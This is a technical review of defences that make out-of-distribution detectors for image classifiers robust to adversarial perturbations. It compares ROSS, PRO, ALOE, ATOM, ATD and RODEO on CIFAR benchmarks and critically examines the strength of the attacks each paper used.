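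| ROSS with fDBD | 52.46 / 80.98 | 64.47 / 74.34 | 84.39 / 59.10 | 51.05 / 81.02 | 60.51 / 74.58 | 81.99 / 58.81 |

As its design suggests, PRO can't lower an inlier's score much further when the attacker has already driven it close to a local minimum, but it still lowers the scores of clean outliers. At 8/255 this raises GEN's AUROC from 26% to 56%. Against attacks on outliers, PRO with GEN reaches only 10.54%. Stoica and colleagues warn that PRO can make a base score worse under such attacks, as happened in one of their CIFAR-100 tests, where fDBD's AUROC fell from 30.40% to 28.38%. On CIFAR-10, PRO improved both base scores at every budget, for attacks on inliers and on outliers.

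ROSS gives similar results whether the attacker perturbs inliers or outliers. Its reported lead of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods comes from attacks on outliers at 8/255, which almost completely defeat PRO. When the attacker perturbs inliers, ROSS with fDBD leads PRO with fDBD by 5 points at 8/255 and trails it by nearly 2 at 2/255.

At 8/255, even the best version, ROSS with fDBD, is close to useless as a filter. It accepts 82% of altered outliers when the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean inliers, and 84% of clean outliers when the threshold is set to accept 95% of altered inliers. A random detector is not much worse, with a false positive rate of 95% and an AUROC of 50%. ROSS with energy nearly matches the random detector when outliers are attacked, at 93.67% and 51.17%. None of these tests perturbs inliers and outliers at once, which would be harder still.

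Any FPR95 gain from ROSS when inliers are attacked comes from the median, not the stability bonus. The attack lowers the inliers' scores, so the recalibrated threshold should fall below $S_{95}$, where ROSS and median smoothing alone make the same decisions. The bonus can still affect AUROC because it changes the order of images above $S_{95}$. Stoica and colleagues don't report results for median smoothing alone under attack, which would have isolated the bonus's effect.

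The amount of noise sets the balance between clean and attacked performance. These figures are for ROSS with GEN.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean | Inliers attacked, 8/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32.19 / 91.15 | 94.35 / 44.82 | 95.68 / 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 36.07 / 89.55 | 92.25 / 54.90 | 85.41 / 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 45.77 / 84.72 | 88.30 / 56.85 | 88.08 / 54.32 |
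| 0.25 | 82.11 / 58.84 | 85.60 / 55.80 | 83.90 / 50.46 |

At level 0.25, the attack hardly changes FPR95, but only because the detector already accepts 82% of clean outliers. Stoica and colleagues call the loss of clean performance at their chosen level, 0.1, minimal, but clean FPR95 is 14 points higher there than at 0.025. The number of copies matters much less. Using 5 copies instead of 25 changed no FPR95 by more than about 1 point, although using 100 instead of 25 lowered it by nearly 4 points for outliers attacked at 4/255.

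### Attacking ROSS itself

The attacks on ROSS in these tables follow the gradient of the base score on the image without noise. ROSS never uses that score, so the attacks target a different detector from the one being tested. This could also explain part of the improvement with more noise, because the gradient at the original image is a poorer guide to the scores of noisier copies. The table can't distinguish a misdirected attack from a robust detector. PRO may have had the same advantage, because an attack on the base score only has to find one high-scoring image, while PRO is fooled only if the score also stays high after the steps it takes to lower it.

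The remedy for any detector that adds noise is to average the gradient over many draws of the noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses this method and calls it expectation over transformation (EOT). For ROSS it is only an approximation, because the averaged gradient is the gradient of the mean of the noisy scores, while the detector uses their median and deviation.

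Stoica and colleagues report one such test in their supplement, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with $N = 5$ noisy samples. The adaptive attack was weaker than the one on the base score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They argue that the base score gives precise gradients while EOT gives noisy estimates, and they cite earlier work in which EOT had no advantage until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.5.

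That may explain why the adaptive attack did poorly, but it doesn't show that ROSS is robust. The adaptive attacker could also have used every altered image that the attack on the base score found, so the best possible attack on ROSS must do at least as much damage as that attack. An adaptive attack that does less is not the best possible one. It could have started from the images that already worked and tried to improve them.

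Five samples is also a small number. To attack a defence that randomly drops pixels, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) averaged 40 gradients per step, which makes the random error in the estimate almost three times smaller than with five. Stoica and colleagues do not report the number of steps or the base score for their adaptive test, which they ran at only one budget.

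*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) gives their position some support. It presents a classifier that also uses randomness when making predictions, and likewise reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD. It backs up this finding with attacks of 1,000 steps and 10 restarts, and with a gradient-free search. For ROSS, the supplement reports only that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade the score at budgets up to 8/255, without naming the attacks or giving figures.

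Nor does a mathematical guarantee fill the gap. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a change $\delta$ of Euclidean length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the true median score of the altered image must lie between two quantiles of the noisy scores of the original image:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

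$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the budget, changing all 3,072 values by one grey level gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.217. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the guarantee then only keeps the median between the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles. At eight grey levels the length is 1.74, more than 17 standard deviations, and the percentiles are too extreme for the guarantee to be useful. It therefore doesn't support the FPR95 of 82% to 84% for ROSS with fDBD, which reflects only the attacks that Stoica and colleagues tried. A better attack could only raise it.

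## Adversarial training with real outlier images

Unlike PRO and ROSS, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. It trains the network on images altered by an attack on its current weights. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed three methods that combine this idea with outliers in the training data: ACET, ALOE and ATOM. Many later defences build on these methods.

### The min-max objective

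Each method minimises some version of

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{inliers}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x,\varepsilon_{\text{in}})} -\log F_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{auxiliary}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x',\varepsilon_{\text{out}})} \ell_{\text{out}}(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is a loss that grows as the network's output for an outlier becomes more like its output for an inlier. The inner maxima represent an attacker who picks the worst allowed change to each image. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for weights that keep the losses low despite these changes. When both budgets are zero, the formula becomes ordinary outlier exposure.

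| Method | Inliers in training | Auxiliary outliers in training | Loss on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | clean | clean | cross-entropy to uniform |
| ADV | attacked | none | none |
| AOE | attacked | clean | cross-entropy to uniform |
| ALOE | attacked | attacked | cross-entropy to uniform |
| ACET | clean | attacked | log of the top probability |
| ATOM | clean | selected, then half of them attacked | −log of an "outlier" class's probability |

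Training approximates the inner maxima with a few steps of PGD. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images while the weights stay fixed, and then the optimizer updates the weights using the perturbed images. If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the network trains against a weaker attack than the one in the formula.

The attack on inliers targets the classifier, since it lowers the probability of the correct class. This still helps the detector, because the top probability can't be lower than the correct class's. On the outlier side, the cross-entropy to uniform is at least $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. An output with a top probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of at least

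$$-0.1\log 0.5 - 0.9\log\tfrac{0.5}{9} \approx 2.67$$

If an outlier's loss stays below 2.67 under every allowed perturbation, its MSP stays below 50%. Training does not guarantee this in practice, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation and the test outliers are different images from those used in training.

### One training step of ACET, ALOE and ATOM

ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) is the method that Hein and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on ReLU networks. One training step works as follows:

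1. Draw a batch of labelled inliers and a batch of noise images.
2. Run PGD on the noise images to raise the log of the top probability.
3. Change the weights to lower the classification loss on the clean inliers plus the log top probability on the attacked noise.

This loss has a possible weakness. If class $k$ has the highest confidence, the slope of $\log F_k$ with respect to its own logit is $1 - F_k$. When an attacked image reaches 99.9% confidence, the slope is therefore only 0.001, even though the attack has succeeded. The cross-entropy to uniform has a slope of about 0.9 at the same point.

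Hein and colleagues trained ACET with noise as the outliers, whereas later methods use photographs. They also tested its robustness to attacks only on noise, as Chen and colleagues point out in the ATOM paper. Results for ACET on attacked photographs come from that paper, for which Chen and colleagues retrained ACET with real auxiliary images.

ALOE attacks both groups. One step on CIFAR-10 looks like this:

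1. Draw 64 labelled inliers and 128 auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Run PGD on each inlier to raise $-\log F_y$.
3. Run PGD on each outlier to raise the cross-entropy to uniform.
4. Hold all the altered images fixed, add the two losses with $\lambda = 0.5$, and take one gradient step on the weights.

PGD starts at a random point and moves one grey level per step. It takes one more step than the number of grey levels in the budget, so it takes two steps at 1/255 and five at 4/255. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a training step at 1/255 takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one.

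In 2020, Augustin, Meinke and Hein proposed RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution), which is similar to ALOE. Both methods perturb in-distribution and outlier images during training, but RATIO limits the Euclidean (L2) length of the perturbation, while ALOE limits the largest change to any pixel value. Because the two methods defend against different sets of perturbed images, their error rates under attack can't be compared directly.

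ATOM gives the classifier an eleventh class for outliers and uses that class's probability, $F_{11}$, to detect them. It also chooses its training outliers afresh for every epoch, that is, for every pass through the 50,000 inliers:

1. Draw 400,000 auxiliary outliers at random and compute $F_{11}$ for each with the current network.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest, which puts the hardest first.
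3. Skip the hardest 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train for one epoch on batches of 64 clean inliers and 128 of the kept outliers. In each batch, attack half of the outliers to lower $F_{11}$, with five PGD steps of two grey levels at a budget of 8/255.

The loss is $-\log F_y$ on inliers and $-\log F_{11}$ on outliers, with $\lambda = 1$. The selection uses clean images and happens before the attack.

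### What each part of ALOE adds

Chen and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ALOE for comparison. ADV is standard adversarial training of classifiers, which uses attacked inliers and no outliers. AOE adds clean outliers to the attacked inliers. The attacked columns below show results when both inliers and outliers are attacked with a budget of 1/255, and the last column gives the accuracy after a separate attack on the classifier at the same budget.

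| Training and score | FPR95, clean | AUROC, clean | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 51.67% | 91.61% | 99.98% | 10.34% | 94.08% | 25.38% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 4.47% | 98.54% | 99.99% | 25.13% | 94.59% | 28.94% |
| ADV, MSP | 66.99% | 87.23% | 98.44% | 66.73% | 92.97% | 84.81% |
| AOE, MSP | 10.46% | 97.76% | 88.91% | 78.39% | 93.35% | 78.60% |
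| ALOE, MSP | 5.47% | 98.34% | 53.99% | 91.26% | 93.89% | 84.02% |
| ALOE, ODIN | 4.48% | 98.55% | 41.59% | 92.69% | 93.89% | 84.02% |

Adversarial training on inliers alone can make a classifier resist attacks without making it a good basis for a detector. It raises AUROC under attack by 56 points, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the detector still accepts 98% of attacked outliers. It also makes detection worse on clean images, raising FPR95 from 52% to 67%.

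Adding clean outliers restores most of the clean performance but leaves FPR95 under attack at 89%. Attacking those outliers during training lowers it to 54%, the largest drop from one row to the next in that column. It also cuts the clean FPR95 from 10% to 5%, about one point above ordinary outlier exposure. So at this small perturbation budget, robustness barely reduces performance on clean images, and the classifier loses only 0.2 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

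Applying ODIN to the ALOE network reduces FPR95 by another 12 points. Part of this gain may come from the incomplete attack on ODIN. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as indirect and "gray-box". Their headline improvement of 58.4 AUROC points, from 34.29% for outlier exposure to 92.69% for ALOE, uses ODIN with both methods.

None of these networks was trained on clean inliers and attacked outliers, the combination ACET and ATOM use, so the table can't show how much attacking the inliers contributes once the outliers are attacked too. With only one run per experiment, differences of a point or two are also hard to interpret.

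Even in the best result, the detector accepts about two in five outliers after a change of one grey level. Detection was worse with CIFAR-100 images as inliers, where ALOE had an FPR95 of 92.01% at 1/255, or 88.50% with ODIN.

### ALOE at two, three and four grey levels

Chen and colleagues repeated the test at larger budgets. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent, with both groups attacked.

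| Training and score | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV, MSP | 98.44 / 66.73 | 99.94 / 56.01 | 99.89 / 49.88 | 99.96 / 48.02 |
| AOE, MSP | 88.91 / 78.39 | 91.79 / 66.92 | 99.96 / 54.43 | 98.40 / 59.16 |
| ALOE, MSP | 53.99 / 91.26 | 75.90 / 83.26 | 83.14 / 73.46 | 82.53 / 75.52 |
| ALOE, ODIN | 41.59 / 92.69 | 68.80 / 85.92 | 79.19 / 77.88 | 78.46 / 78.83 |

ALOE outperforms the reduced versions at every perturbation budget, but its FPR95 exceeds 80% at a budget of three grey levels. It performs slightly better at four grey levels than at three.

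That reversal probably arose because Chen and colleagues trained a new network for each budget, although they don't say so. AOE also improves when the budget rises from 3/255 to 4/255, by nearly 5 AUROC points, while ADV gets a little worse. This mixed pattern would be unsurprising if each cell came from its own training run.

The attack may also be partly responsible. Outlier exposure doesn't depend on the attacker's budget, so its network should have been the same in every test. On traffic signs, its AUROC fell from 96.09% at 1/255 to 83.06% at 2/255, 68.62% at 3/255 and 66.91% at 4/255. The first two increases in budget lowered it by about 13 and 14 points, and the last by less than 2. If the ten-step attack gained so little from the last increase, a somewhat luckier training run at 4/255 would be enough to reverse the order.

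The ALOE rows come from separate networks, each trained for the budget it faced, so they don't show how one detector degrades as an attacker exceeds its training budget. Chen and colleagues report classification accuracy only for 1/255, so the loss of accuracy from training at 4/255 is unknown.

### Outlier mining

ATOM's selection rule is meant to reduce training on outliers that hardly affect the weights. Chen and colleagues found that without selection, the scores $F_{11}$ of most auxiliary outliers soon move close to 1. The slope of $-\log F_{11}$ with respect to the eleventh logit is $F_{11} - 1$, so an outlier with $F_{11} = 0.99$ contributes a slope of magnitude 0.01, one-fiftieth of the slope at $F_{11} = 0.5$.

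Skipping the hardest eighth, by contrast, is meant to keep inliers out of the outlier training data. Even after the CIFAR images themselves are removed, 80 Million Tiny Images still contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, such as trucks and frogs. The network correctly gives these a low $F_{11}$, which places them at the hard end of the list. Training on them as outliers would make the network more likely to reject real inliers.

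On CIFAR-10, ATOM's false positive rate at a false negative rate of 5% was 1.69% on clean outliers and 20.55% under an attack on the outliers at 8/255. Two reduced versions separate the effects of mining and of the attack in training:

| Training | FPR, clean | FPR, outliers attacked at 8/255 | AUROC, outliers attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outliers, half attacked | 2.65% | 44.31% | 68.64% |
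| Mined outliers, none attacked | 1.87% | 99.90% | 1.22% |
| ATOM (mined outliers, half attacked) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 88.94% |

Mining without attacks gives no protection at all. Added to adversarial training, it halves the false positive rate under attack.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from choosing *hard* outliers. Chen and colleagues also varied the share $q$ of hardest outliers that the rule skips before it keeps the next quarter:

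| Outliers kept | FPR, clean | FPR, outliers attacked | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter ($q = 0$) | 2.24% | 36.80% | 73.11% |
| Next quarter after the hardest eighth ($q = 0.125$) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 88.94% |
| Second quarter ($q = 0.25$) | 2.34% | 24.93% | 94.83% |
| Third quarter ($q = 0.5$) | 4.03% | 22.39% | 95.16% |
| Easiest quarter ($q = 0.75$) | 5.35% | 21.87% | 93.37% |

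Chen and colleagues' conclusion that training on easy outliers worsens performance holds for clean images. Under attack, however, training on the easiest quarter gave nearly the same false positive rate as the chosen setting and a better AUROC. Its false positive rate was also half that of training on random outliers. The four settings with low false positive rates all leave out the hardest eighth of outliers, while random sampling and $q = 0$ include it. Removing mislabelled inliers may therefore matter more here than concentrating on hard outliers. An attack can also turn an easy outlier into a hard one, which would restore its influence on training.

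This reading is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run and because the easiest quarter did poorly on CIFAR-100, where its false positive rate under attack was 62.66%, compared with 34.66% for $q = 0.125$.

The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter. It models inliers as a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions and the detector as a ball that should enclose the cloud. A parameter $\gamma$ sets the margin between inliers and outliers. Finding the ball's centre takes on the order of $d/\gamma^2$ inliers, and mined outliers reduce this to $d/\gamma^4$. The paper's example uses $\gamma \approx d^{1/8}$. With $d = 3072$, the number of inliers then falls from about 400 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

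However, the theorem's conditions are far from those of CIFAR-10. The general result requires a number of auxiliary outliers that grows like $e^{C\gamma^4}$ for some large constant $C$, and even $C = 1$ gives about $10^{24}$ in this example. The theorem also requires the budget to be below roughly $\sigma\gamma^2/d$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the cloud in each dimension. For CIFAR-10 pixel values, which have a typical spread of about 0.25, this limit is less than a fifth of a grey level.

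ATOM didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, which was 95.20%, compared with 94.39% after ordinary training. When rejected inliers count as errors, ATOM's accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.33% against 91.76%, because MSP more often rejects images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Training ATOM took 21 hours on one graphics card, compared with 2.5 hours for an ordinary network and 5 for outlier exposure.

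The ATOM paper attacked only outliers in both training and testing, so it never measured how many inliers the detector rejects under attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later found the detector very weak against attacks on inliers.

### From auxiliary outliers to unseen ones

A detector trained on attacked pictures from the web has to withstand attacks on house numbers and textures that it has never seen. In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues give a bound on how well this can work. Let $R_{\text{aux}}(G)$ be the robust detection error of a detector $G$ on inliers and auxiliary outliers, and $R_{\text{test}}(G)$ the same error with test outliers. Then

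$$R_{\text{test}}(G) \le \min_{G^*} R_{\text{test}}(G^*) + R_{\text{aux}}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

The minimum is over all detectors of the kind considered. For any two such detectors, the difference between their false positive rates under attack may depend on the outlier set. The term $d$ is the largest increase in this difference, over all pairs of detectors, from the auxiliary set to the test set. The inlier errors are the same in both settings and cancel, leaving only $d$, which is halved because outliers make up half of the test.

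The bound shows which conditions training needs to succeed, but it probably gives no useful numerical guarantee for neural networks. If the detector class contains one detector that fails on every test outlier but on no auxiliary outlier, and another that does the opposite, then $d = 2$ and the bound exceeds 100%.

The ATOM experiments offer more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues chose $q$ with 10,000 held-out images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same source as the training outliers. With the chosen setting, the false positive rates were:

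| Outliers tested | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training source | 4.77% | 5.42% |
| The six test sets | 1.69% | 20.55% |

On clean images, outliers in the held-out set are harder to detect than those in the new outlier sets, presumably because the held-out set contains pictures close to CIFAR-10. Under attack, the new sets become harder: the attack multiplies the rate on them by twelve but barely changes it on the held-out set, whose outliers are of a familiar kind. Good clean detection transferred to new outlier sets much better than robustness did.

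The auxiliary images also affect the comparison between methods. Chen and colleagues retrained ACET and ATOM with another network, using random crops from a shrunken version of ImageNet instead of the Tiny Images. Each cell gives the false positive rate on clean outliers, then on outliers attacked at 8/255.

| Network and auxiliary outliers | ACET | ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Tiny Images | 12.28% / 74.45% | 1.69% / 20.55% |
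| WideResNet, Tiny Images | 3.19% / 40.22% | 1.50% / 33.66% |
| DenseNet, ImageNet crops | 10.72% / 17.10% | 4.08% / 7.46% |

The paper's introduction and main results stress ATOM's 54-point lead over ACET, which comes from the first row of the table. The lead shrinks to 7 points on the other network and 10 with the other auxiliary images. Changing the auxiliary images improved ACET's result more than switching to ATOM did. With the ImageNet crops, ATOM did best when trained on the hardest quarter. Chen and colleagues found far fewer near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images in that source, so the result fits the idea that mislabelled inliers are the reason to skip the hardest images.

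Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, criticise this whole line of work, arguing that adversarial training makes the data more complex and that outliers can arise in too many ways. ATOM's different results on held-out and test outliers support the second point. *RODEO* still combines outlier exposure with adversarial training, but argues that this succeeds only with suitable training outliers, which it generates instead of collecting.

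### Attacked synthetic outliers in 2025

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, return to attacking auxiliary outliers, with an attack that needs much less computation. Their method, AOE, leaves the inliers clean and attacks the outliers, which is the reverse of the AOE in the ALOE paper. The outliers are about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the inliers, rather than real photographs. BigGAN's random input is spread more widely than usual to make the images less realistic.

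Starting from a finished WideResNet, Botschen and colleagues continue training for ten epochs. Each outlier gets a single step that lowers its energy, and so raises its detection score:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big)$$

The network then learns to give a uniform output on $\hat x$. The default $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which is half the full range if the images are on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 grey levels if they are standardised. Either way, the step is far larger than the budgets of ALOE and ATOM.

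The main aim is better detection of clean outliers. With the energy score on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight outlier sets, FPR95 was 43.7% for ordinary training, 28.9% for outlier exposure on the generated images and 16.0% for the new method. Adding random noise to the same images gave 16.3%, so the direction of the step made little difference here. It helped more on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 was 31.2% with noise and 24.7% with the attack. The Mahalanobis score on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an FPR95 of 17.0% without any training outliers. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.6% to 94.4%.

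Botschen and colleagues test the detector against an attacker at budgets from 0 to 1. In their plots, it loses AUROC more slowly than a detector trained with plain outlier exposure and always stays above chance. But the attacker takes a single step, and follows the gradient of the outlier exposure loss instead of the gradient of the energy score that the detector uses. This attack closely resembles the one used in training, and networks trained on single-step attacks can resist such attacks while still failing against PGD.

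The results for plain outlier exposure also suggest that the attack was weak. Its AUROC dropped below chance only at budgets above 0.75, and only on some outlier sets. In the ATOM paper, 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered the AUROC of outlier exposure on a WideResNet to 0.26%. Differences in training images and scores are unlikely to explain such a gap on their own.

A budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, which falls within the first 3% of the horizontal axis in these plots, and the paper gives no separate figures for it. The paper also doesn't test attacks on inliers. Botschen and colleagues tried perturbing inliers during training but dropped the idea because it significantly degraded performance. They also report that training with PGD gave consistently worse results than training with the single-step attack. They didn't test the finished detector against PGD, so it is unclear from that comparison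 which kind of training gives more protection against an attacker.

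## Training and testing at a budget of 8/255

The ALOE tests used perturbations of at most 4/255, and the ATOM tests used 8/255 but perturbed only the outliers. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both inliers and outliers at 8/255, the usual budget for robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. Most later defences report results at this budget.

### The 2022 retest

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested every defence at 8/255. AT (plain adversarial training on attacked inliers) and HAT are defences for classifiers, while OSAD, ALOE and AOE are designed for detection. AOE here means training on attacked inliers and clean outliers, as in the ALOE paper. For comparison, the retest includes two undefended systems, a vision transformer and OpenGAN. OpenGAN trains a discriminator to distinguish inliers from artificial outliers produced by a generator, and the discriminator's output is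 the detection score. All the other networks needed a separate score, and the team tried MSP, OpenMax, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis.

The attack was ten-step PGD along the gradient of the detection score. The outliers came from eight sets: MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, photographs of birds, photographs of flowers, and COIL-100, a collection of object photographs. The table gives the average AUROC over these sets, with one score per network. For ATOM and for ATD, the method introduced in the retest, the attack used 100 steps instead of ten.

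| Detector | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| AT, Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 23.2% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| AOE, MSP | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
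| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When both inliers and outliers are attacked, every earlier detector falls below 50%, the level of a random detector. The claim that almost all of them do worse than random depends on attacking both groups. When only one group is attacked, HAT stays between 54.8% and 64.8% with all four scores, and ALOE with MSP also stays above 50%. These are poor detectors, but attacking only one group would not reverse their ranking of inliers and outliers.

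ATOM does worst of the trained defences because its training never perturbs an inlier. At a budget of 1/255, attacking the training outliers raised ALOE's AUROC under attack 13 points above AOE's. At 8/255, the two are level, and HAT, which trains without outliers, beats both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that training on outliers helps only when they are a close proxy for the test outliers. Their results by outlier set fit this, since ALOE does far better on the two scene collections, LSUN and iSUN, than on the other six sets.

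At 4/255 with both groups attacked, ALOE's AUROC is also lower in the retest (37.3%) than in the original paper by Chen and colleagues (75.5%). The two networks were trained at different budgets and tested on different outliers, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A robust AUROC may depend on the training budget and the outliers as well as the training method.

### ATD: a discriminator on robust features

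ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) starts from OpenGAN and adds adversarial training. Its three networks do separate jobs:

1. A HAT classifier, trained beforehand, loses its last layer. What remains is a feature extractor $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, which an attack moves less than it would in an ordinary network.
2. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial outlier features. It never produces an image.
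3. A discriminator $D$ reads a list of features and outputs a number between 0 and 1, higher for inliers. This is the detection score.

In each training step, PGD perturbs the real inliers to lower $D(f(x))$ and the real auxiliary outliers to raise it. The auxiliary outliers are photographs of dishes from a collection called Food-101. The discriminator then learns to score the attacked inliers high and the attacked and generated outliers low, while the generator learns to make features that the discriminator accepts:

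$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\log\min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(x'+\delta))\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, real and generated outliers have equal weight. After 20 epochs, Azizmalayeri and colleagues keep the discriminator that did best on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that they exclude from the test.

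The generated features are not attacked, on the reasoning that the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and so its outputs are adversarial. This is true only in a loose sense, because PGD searches for the worst change within a pixel budget, while the generator has no budget and can produce features that no real image could have. Features are easier to generate than images because they have fewer dimensions, so the generator can cover more kinds of outlier before training becomes unstable.

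A two-dimensional example in the paper shows why training needs to attack both the real inliers and the real outliers. If training attacks only the inliers, the decision boundary moves outwards and leaves a margin around them, so a small change no longer gets an inlier rejected. If it attacks only the outliers, the boundary closes in on the inliers, which makes outliers harder to disguise but makes it easier to get an inlier rejected. The weight $\alpha$ therefore also sets the trade-off between the two error rates.

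On CIFAR-10, ATD's two-sided AUROC of 69.3% is 28 points above the best earlier result. At 4/255 it is 88.3%, against 63.3% for HAT with OpenMax. The ablation shows where the gain comes from:

| Version | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature extractor instead of HAT | 70.6% | 26.3% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| HAT features, discriminator trained without attacks | 94.7% | 74.1% | 72.0% | 51.1% |
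| No feature extractor, generator makes images | 91.6–92.3% | 77.6–78.9% | 75.8–77.1% | 54.6–56.0% |
| Full ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The ranges cover two versions, one of which also attacks the generated images, and the two differ by less than 2 points everywhere. With an ordinary feature extractor, the two-sided AUROC is 2.9%, far worse than with no extractor. An ordinarily trained discriminator on HAT's features gives 51.1%, more than HAT reached with any of the four standard scores. Training the discriminator adversarially adds 18 points but loses 0.4 points on clean images.

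The generator's contribution is harder to judge because the ablation doesn't include a version that keeps the HAT features and the attacked food photographs but drops the generator. The claim that generated outliers can stand in for unseen ones therefore rests more on argument than on measurement.

### RODEO: outliers from a diffusion model

*RODEO* generates images instead of features. The images are meant to resemble the inliers as closely as possible without belonging to them. The method starts from an experiment on ALOE and ATD with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. Replacing the auxiliary images with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise markedly reduced both detectors' performance, especially under attack.

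A model with Gaussian clouds explains why distance could matter. Inliers have mean 0, test outliers have mean $a$, training outliers have mean $a'$, and all three clouds have standard deviation 1 in every direction. The best classifier for the training data puts its boundary halfway between 0 and $a'$. If an attacker can move each point by a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, the error rates are

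$$\text{FNR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\right), \qquad \text{FPR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

Take test outliers at distance 4 in the same direction as the training outliers, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

| Distance of the training outliers | FNR | FPR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
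| 6 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 31.5% |

When training outliers are too far from the normal data, the detector's boundary is too far out, and attacked test outliers end up inside it. The theorem in *RODEO* covers only this case, since it assumes that the training outliers are at least as far away as the test outliers. The top row shows that training outliers can also be too near. They work best at the same distance as the test outliers, but nobody knows that distance in advance.

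A companion result concerns variety. A single cloud of training outliers protects one direction, and a test outlier on the opposite side goes undetected, which gives a worst-case error of 50%. Clouds all around the inliers remove the gap. The method therefore aims for outliers that are both near and varied:

1. A word-embedding model finds words close to each inlier label, and a filter drops words that are too close in meaning. For the label "screw", one such word is "nail". The method also adds damaged versions of the label, such as "broken screw".
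2. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, starts from an inlier with noise added. The starting point is a random 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise, so some outliers keep much of the original and others little.
3. At each step, CLIP compares the emerging picture with the chosen words, and the gradient of their similarity steers the picture towards those words.
4. A second filter discards pictures that CLIP still matches to the inlier label.
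5. A classifier with one extra class for outliers trains on inliers and generated outliers, with a ten-step PGD attack on both. The extra class supplies the detection score.

The attacks target the detection score for both inliers and outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, RODEO has an AUROC of 93.2% on clean images and 69.5% under 1,000-step PGD, compared with 94.3% and 69.1% for ATD. RODEO's AUROC is only slightly lower under AutoAttack, at 69.0%. On this benchmark, RODEO's elaborate outlier generation brings no clear gain over ATD.

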